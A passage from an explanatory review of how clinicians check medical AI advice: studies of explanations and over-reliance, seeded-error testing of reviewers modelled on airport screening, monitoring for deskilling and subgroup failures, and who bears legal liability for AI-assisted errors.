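| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
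| Two options with probabilities and reasoning | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the explanations more harmful, because adding the reasoning to wrong advice led to a loss of 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without them. Based on the published standard errors, that difference could be due to chance. The table also supports a more favorable view of probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students who saw them put more points on the right drug, with or without the reasoning, but when the AI was right, they put fewer points on the right drug. Probabilities seem to have made students more cautious about all of the advice, although the second option may also have helped by sometimes being the right drug.

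*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

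Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to spot GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the single diagnosis, and 80.0% with the list.

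Some of the gain came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step and in 15 when asked only for a diagnosis, a difference of 5 percentage points. Radiologists did 7.2 points better with the reasoning than with the single diagnosis. This advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant in the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. The researchers attribute the lack of significance partly to excluding the cases where AI support mattered most.

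The list may have done badly because five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. In one published example, the right diagnosis was a melanoma that had spread from the eye. The list began with metastatic carcinoma, which is similar enough to be tempting, and did not include melanoma. However, the list's first choice was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step version, so radiologists did not face the same mistakes in both formats.

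### Heat maps, similar cases and expertise

A study in the journal *Radiology* compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays: boxes around suspicious areas and similar images from past cases. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with simulated AI advice. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, a difference that could be due to chance.

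Physicians also accepted the advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. One would expect this, because seeing what a box contains takes only a glance, while comparing two X-rays takes longer. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

*Nature Medicine* published a larger comparison in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease shown in photographs. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or an LLM's written rationale.

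The public followed the rationale most. It raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. The prediction and confidence score alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Heat maps and similar images had effects between these in both cases. The rationale also produced the largest average gain, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images.

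The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the study, presents this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. The accuracy figures can't establish that, because the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left little room for their accuracy to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be scored the same as one who rejected the AI's diagnosis and kept their own wrong one.

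The physicians gained most from the prediction and confidence score alone and least from the LLM's rationale, though the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance. With the rationale, however, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half judged each image before seeing it, and the others saw it first and then reconsidered the image with the answer hidden. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy among either physicians or the public. But the preprint reports that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse results on images the AI got wrong. It also increased the share of "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians, the largest increase in this share was 19 percentage points, in the group given the LLM's rationale.

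*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The measure of deference is too crude to support so firm a conclusion. Each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70% to 80% chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. Many of the physicians counted as deferential may therefore not have known the answer, although this doesn't explain why their share rose when the AI's answer was shown first.

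### Information without a recommendation

A tool could also organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the clinician. The clinician would then have no wrong recommendation to follow, but a misleading summary could still do harm.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma clinicians to decide whether injured children in simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants heard each child's injuries and examination findings over about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding. In some cases, a simulated AI display collected the findings as they came in and marked abnormal or worsening vital signs. In others, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

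The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with both the information and the recommendation as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the information alone (0.79 to 1.98), which could be due to chance. The two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendation was necessary. Neither display slowed participants down.

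It is also unclear how the recommendations helped. In about a third of the decisions, participants had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Seeing a right recommendation led them to correct a wrong answer only 15 times. Answers that participants settled before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% with information alone and 56% without AI. The recommendation can't have produced those early answers, although the 64% figure leaves out people who changed their minds after seeing it.

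Participants worried about relying too much on recommendations but tended to regard the organised information as objective. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that organised information can also mislead, by emphasising the wrong finding or omitting one that nobody has collected yet. They suggest that such displays should show what is missing. A doctor can then immediately ask for, say, a blood pressure reading that nobody has taken.

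### Why some explanations help more than others

These studies disagree partly because they compared different things. The 12.2-point gain in the radiology experiment is relative to working without AI, so it includes the value of GPT-4's diagnosis. Khanna and colleagues compared the same AI's advice with and without an explanation. A hospital that already has a tool needs this second comparison to decide whether to turn on explanations.

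The designs also differ in whether an explanation could cast doubt on the AI's answer. In the dermatology experiments, the similar images always had the diagnosis the AI had predicted, and the LLM wrote its rationale to explain a prediction another model had already made. Both would seem to support the prediction whether or not it was right. If the software had shown the most similar images regardless of diagnosis, a mixture of melanomas and harmless moles would have warned the user that the case was doubtful. Jabbour's image-based explanations, which did little to expose a biased model, may have had the same weakness.

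CORA's citations could fail to support its answer, and for 13 of its 24 wrong answers, most raters found no support in them. This gave physicians a reason to resist, and they usually did. The red light in Qazi's second trial works similarly, because it appears only when the output of other LLMs casts doubt on the recommendation. A display that can visibly fail to support a recommendation is more useful to a reviewer than one that always offers some support, provided that the reviewer doesn't take support as proof that the recommendation is correct.

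The more reviewers know, the more of an explanation they can check. Among people given the same skin photographs, medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did. An expert can compare a rationale with what a disease normally looks like, but a novice may learn what to look for from the rationale itself. Explanations may therefore protect patients least on wards where junior staff use a tool because no specialist is available.

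Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is very confident, or mainly to less competent users. They estimate that either policy would work better than always showing explanations, but they calculated this from their students' results and tested neither policy. The first policy would show users persuasive explanations for the AI's most confident mistakes, and the second would give explanations to the people least able to check them.

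Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn when its search found little, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only matches the topic, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. The physicians in their study already had to judge every cited passage before changing an answer, which is more checking than most clinics could enforce. They still abandoned 15 of the 23 correct answers that a citation seemed to contradict. It might be more useful to require physicians to find the words in the passage that apply to their patient, but nobody has tested this.

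## Testing the review in service and deciding who answers for it

A hospital cannot learn from published experiments how well its own clinicians will check its own tool, but it can start by establishing whether they are able to check it. In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set four conditions for human judgement to keep patients safe. According to the summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, reviewers need to know the system, have enough time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. A hospital could find out whether its own reviewers meet each condition.

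| Condition | What to inspect | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Ask reviewers on shift which patients the tool is unsuitable for and what it does when a test result is missing | Staff have completed the briefing but can't answer |
| Time | Compare how long a proper check takes with how long reviewers spend on each case | Reviewers accept recommendations within seconds, especially late in a shift |
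| Authority | Compare how often junior and senior staff overrule the tool, and ask what happened when they did | Junior staff almost never overrule it, or need a senior's permission |
| Ability to intervene | Reject a recommendation in a test copy of the software and see what happens | The order goes through anyway, or rejecting takes far more steps than accepting |

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example of a doctor whose authority over an AI is only nominal. The doctor sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor may overrule the AI, but must then document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. Agreeing with the AI takes less work, even though it could lead to unnecessary and harmful care.

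Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The physicians in Biro's study, for example, could edit every draft but missed most of the errors. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that human vigilance is too unreliable to depend on and proposes designing systems to support it. If lapses of attention are normal, telling staff to be careful won't eliminate them, and a hospital needs to know how many errors get through.

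### Measuring what reviewers catch

For each case, the hospital should record the clinician's first judgement, the AI's recommendation, the final decision and, when it becomes known, the right answer. It can then count how often clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one and a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose that clinicians reviewing 500 cases changed 30 answers for the better and 10 for the worse after seeing the AI's recommendations. The AI helped on balance, but these totals don't show how often clinicians kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it. That retention rate would be 90% if the AI had contradicted 100 of their right answers, but only 17% if it had contradicted 12.

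Someone should also check a random sample of cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. AHRQ warns that clinicians may scrutinise an output less when it supports what they already suspect, and a count of changed answers won't include errors that the clinician and the AI both made from the start.

An accurate tool makes too few errors in ordinary cases to show how well reviewers catch them. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 20 mistakes in 2,000 cases, and the hospital may never learn of some of them. The hospital can get more data by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, and checking whether reviewers catch them.

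Suppose a department seeds 60 errors and its reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. If the tool makes 100 real errors a year and they are as easy to catch as the seeded ones, reviewers will miss about 16 to 37 of them.

That is precise enough to show that the department needs another safeguard, but it reveals little about individual reviewers. If five reviewers shared the 60 errors equally, one who caught nine out of 12 would also score 75%, but with an interval of about 47% to 91%. Small batches also can't show whether a change has helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 85%, the department would need about 250 seeded errors before the change and 250 after it.

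The hospital should also count how many sound recommendations the same reviewers overrule, because someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

A seeded error must never reach a patient. After the clinician decides, the software must hold the case, reveal the seeded error, restore the real recommendation and ask for a new decision, whether or not the clinician noticed the error. Even a short delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so seeding live cases makes sense only for work that can wait. It is safer to add completed cases from past patients to the reviewer's worklist. These cases also allow a hospital to test for omission errors. Hiding a sepsis alert for a patient on the ward would be indefensible, but a hospital can remove the AI's mark from an old mammogram with a known cancer.

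### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate doesn't show whether a review works, though hospitals can count overrides easily because the software already logs them. The invented example below illustrates this with 1,000 recommendations in each of two departments.

| | Department A | Department B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 9 | 15 |
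| Right recommendations overruled | 11 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 1 | 85 |

Suppose Department A has a good tool and attentive reviewers, while Department B has a poor tool and reviewers who accept almost everything. Planting 30 known errors in each department's AI output would distinguish them, since reviewers should catch about 27 in A and only four or five in B.

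A low rate can also mean that the tool is good and the reviewer is inattentive, because people stop looking closely when they rarely find a mistake. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, because the developer may have improved the tool or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

### Lessons from airport screening

Airports use seeded errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the false image. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

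In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software had added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who did well on the projected images were more likely to find these items. However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. A hospital should therefore expect its reviewers to do worse on real errors than on seeded ones, unless the seeded ones are just as hard.

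Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests each screener needed for a fair comparison. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took 214 tests on average. If a clinician reviewed 100 AI recommendations a week and 3% contained seeded errors, it would take about eight months to reach 100 tests and 16 months to reach 214. By then the developer might have updated the tool. Hospitals should therefore use seeded errors to judge the review as a whole, not to rank or discipline staff.

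One objection to the airport method is that the tests can look artificial. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). A later analysis, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), found flaws in one image in six, with only a small effect on detection. Clinical errors that a researcher invents may look equally artificial. Reusing the tool's real mistakes would help, as would asking a clinician to vet each one.

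A test can also become less useful as people grow familiar with it. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years to around 90%, and the test distinguished less well between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones as scores approach 90%.

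Seeded errors also affect how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter T among shapes like the letter L. Extra trials that always contained a T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the rare targets without raising more false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials. If clinicians are similar, a hospital that seeds only wrong drug doses might train its reviewers to notice wrong doses but do little to help them notice missed diagnoses. The catch rate for seeded errors would then make the review look better than it was. Finding letters on a screen is very different from checking a medical record, so this result is more a reason to vary the seeded errors than a prediction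 about clinicians.

Clinicians may also object to being deceived. The airport's screeners knew about the tests, and a hospital can also tell staff that it seeds errors but not when. The effect on their trust in the tool is a bigger worry. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and the hospital seeds errors in another 3% of cases, reviewers will see about four wrong recommendations for every one the tool makes itself. That could lead them to reject good advice. Revealing each seeded error promptly should limit this effect, and seeding errors only for short periods would limit it further.

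### What no single reviewer can see

Seeded errors test the reviewers but do not measure how often the tool is wrong or for which patients. Individual clinicians cannot easily notice this. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice when the tool started giving only wrong answers, and real tools usually deteriorate more gradually.

Failure in one group of patients is even harder to notice. Suppose 5% of patients with a disease belong to a group in which a tool misses 30% of cases, compared with 10% in everyone else. A doctor who sees 40 patients with the disease in a year will see about two from that group, and the tool has a 49% chance of catching the disease in both. A hospital that sees 1,000 such patients a year will see about 50 from the group, and the tool will miss the disease in about 15 of them. The 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from 19% to 44%,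 clearly above the 10% in everyone else.

In a related argument, Abulibdeh (2026) says in *Who's really in the loop?* that some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and that a review relying on one supposedly neutral clinician will not detect them. Abulibdeh calls human review more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. That is too sweeping about review in general, since the physicians in Festor's study stopped most of the dangerous doses, but it is right about this kind of harm. More attentive reviewers would not solve the problem, because each would still see too few cases to detect it.

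A monitoring team can compare the tool's results month by month, between patient groups, and before and after each update. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes two sources of data for this. While clinicians use the tool, the hospital can log what they edit, accept and override. It can also run the tool without showing anyone its output, and compare that output with what happens to the patients.

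If an alert during live monitoring leads a doctor to give treatment early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a simple count may record the alert as false. Silent running avoids this problem because nobody sees the alerts, so they can't change the outcome. The hospital can run a new version silently before switching to it, although this won't show how clinicians will respond to it.

Monitoring a tool's performance in small groups of patients takes months or years of data, and combining several characteristics makes the groups smaller still. The hospital also needs to learn the right answer for patients the tool cleared, not just those it flagged, or it will never find the missed cases. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA calls for tracking AI tools in a way similar to drug surveillance. Pooling reports across hospitals would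 help detect rare failures that no single hospital could distinguish from chance.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who checks an AI for missed polyps must be able to find polyps without it. Most reviews similarly require skill that doesn't depend on the tool, so a tool that eroded its users' skill would gradually make them worse at catching its mistakes.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, after which it turned on or off automatically according to the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before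 and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is about a fifth fewer patients with a detected adenoma. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the study was observational, so other differences may explain some of it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to AI-free procedures. The paper also doesn't report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried more on days without AI, they had become less careful and might not have lost any skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

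A later study found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after its removal. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
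| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result could be a temporary effect. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, unlike the Polish one, so both results could be right if the Polish endoscopists were missing mainly small adenomas.

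The Norwegian study can't rule out a modest decline in detection without AI. Some inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. That group's last phase also came an average of about 17 months after its first, so extra practice could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also held steady.

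Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing, which seems fair. But even a loss that occurs only while people are using the AI would matter to a hospital that relies on those people to check the AI every day.

A hospital can watch for this by copying the Polish centres and switching the tool off on randomly chosen days. That would deprive some patients of any benefit from the AI, so for scans and other stored images it would be better to have clinicians read a set of past cases without AI every few months. The results would also give the hospital a current figure for unaided accuracy, which it needs to work out whether the review is worthwhile.

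### Who gets the blame

Clinicians can be blamed for accepting an AI's mistake and for overruling the AI when it was right. To test how jurors might treat both situations, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to imagine they were jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. A 2026 experiment used the brain case again, with 282 participants. The results for the brain case come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and from the 2026 study's abstract, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

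| Experiment | What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | No mention of AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% |
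| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had made it too, so agreeing with the AI offered little protection. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that disagreeing with it was much worse, with 79% of jurors in the chest case siding with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

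These results give radiologists a reason to follow an AI's warnings even when they think the AI is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and further tests. The experiments behind these results didn't measure what radiologists do, but in the sham-AI experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists ordered more unnecessary scans when they believed the AI's result would stay on file.

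Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, which gives clinicians and hospitals a reason to keep good local figures. They were also more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. However, that radiologist had read the scan twice, so the experiment can't show whether jurors cared about the order or the extra effort. A hospital that adopts an independent first assessment for legal protection should still check whether it helps patients, since the evidence on that is mixed.

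The participants read short summaries. They heard no lawyers or expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also settle out of court. In the versions described here, a missed finding always harmed the patient. None involved a radiologist who followed a false alarm and caused an unnecessary operation, so we don't know whether jurors would forgive that more easily.

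### Who should answer for an error

One reason to hold clinicians responsible is that only they can examine the patient, notice that the recommendation doesn't fit and refuse to follow it. Patients also need an identifiable person to answer for their care. Sánchez contrasts a clinician's own reasoning, for which one licensed person is accountable, with an algorithm's advice, for which accountability is spread among developers, hospitals and users. If clinicians faced no consequences for approving a bad recommendation, some would probably check less carefully. The nurse who gave diltiazem had access to the correct medication record, and it would be odd to blame only the cabinet's manufacturer.

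Critics of leaving responsibility with the clinician alone argue that it assumes control the clinician often lacks. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the management professor Christopher Myers says that AI can place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. Myers and two co-authors argue that people assume the user controls the technology and so put too much blame on the user. Bettelheim reports their observation that people consistently consider physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that adopted it or the regulators. Toro-Tobon similarly complains that putting a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

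In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The disclosure and insurance proposals are easier to defend than a complete shield, which could protect a doctor who ignored a clear contradiction in the patient's notes. The JAMA summit report calls for shared responsibility, mainly in the sense of involving developers, clinicians, regulators and patients throughout a tool's life. That doesn't settle who should compensate a patient after a particular error.

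It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. A developer that knew its tool failed on scarred skin and didn't disclose it should answer for the resulting mistakes. So should a hospital that gave reviewers 30 seconds per case, or kept using a tool after monitoring showed that its performance had declined. A clinician should answer for ignoring evidence that a competent colleague would have noticed and acted on in the same conditions. Many errors will involve more than one of these failures, and a court would have to divide the blame.

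Testing reviewers with seeded errors could help settle who answers for a missed error. If a department's reviewers miss a quarter of a certain kind of error, a clinician who misses one has probably done no worse than colleagues would have, and the hospital knew the risk when it kept the tool in use. This may discourage hospitals from collecting the figures, because a patient's lawyer could ask for them. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by barring the results from lawsuits, but injured patients would then lose the best evidence that the hospital had relied on a weak check.
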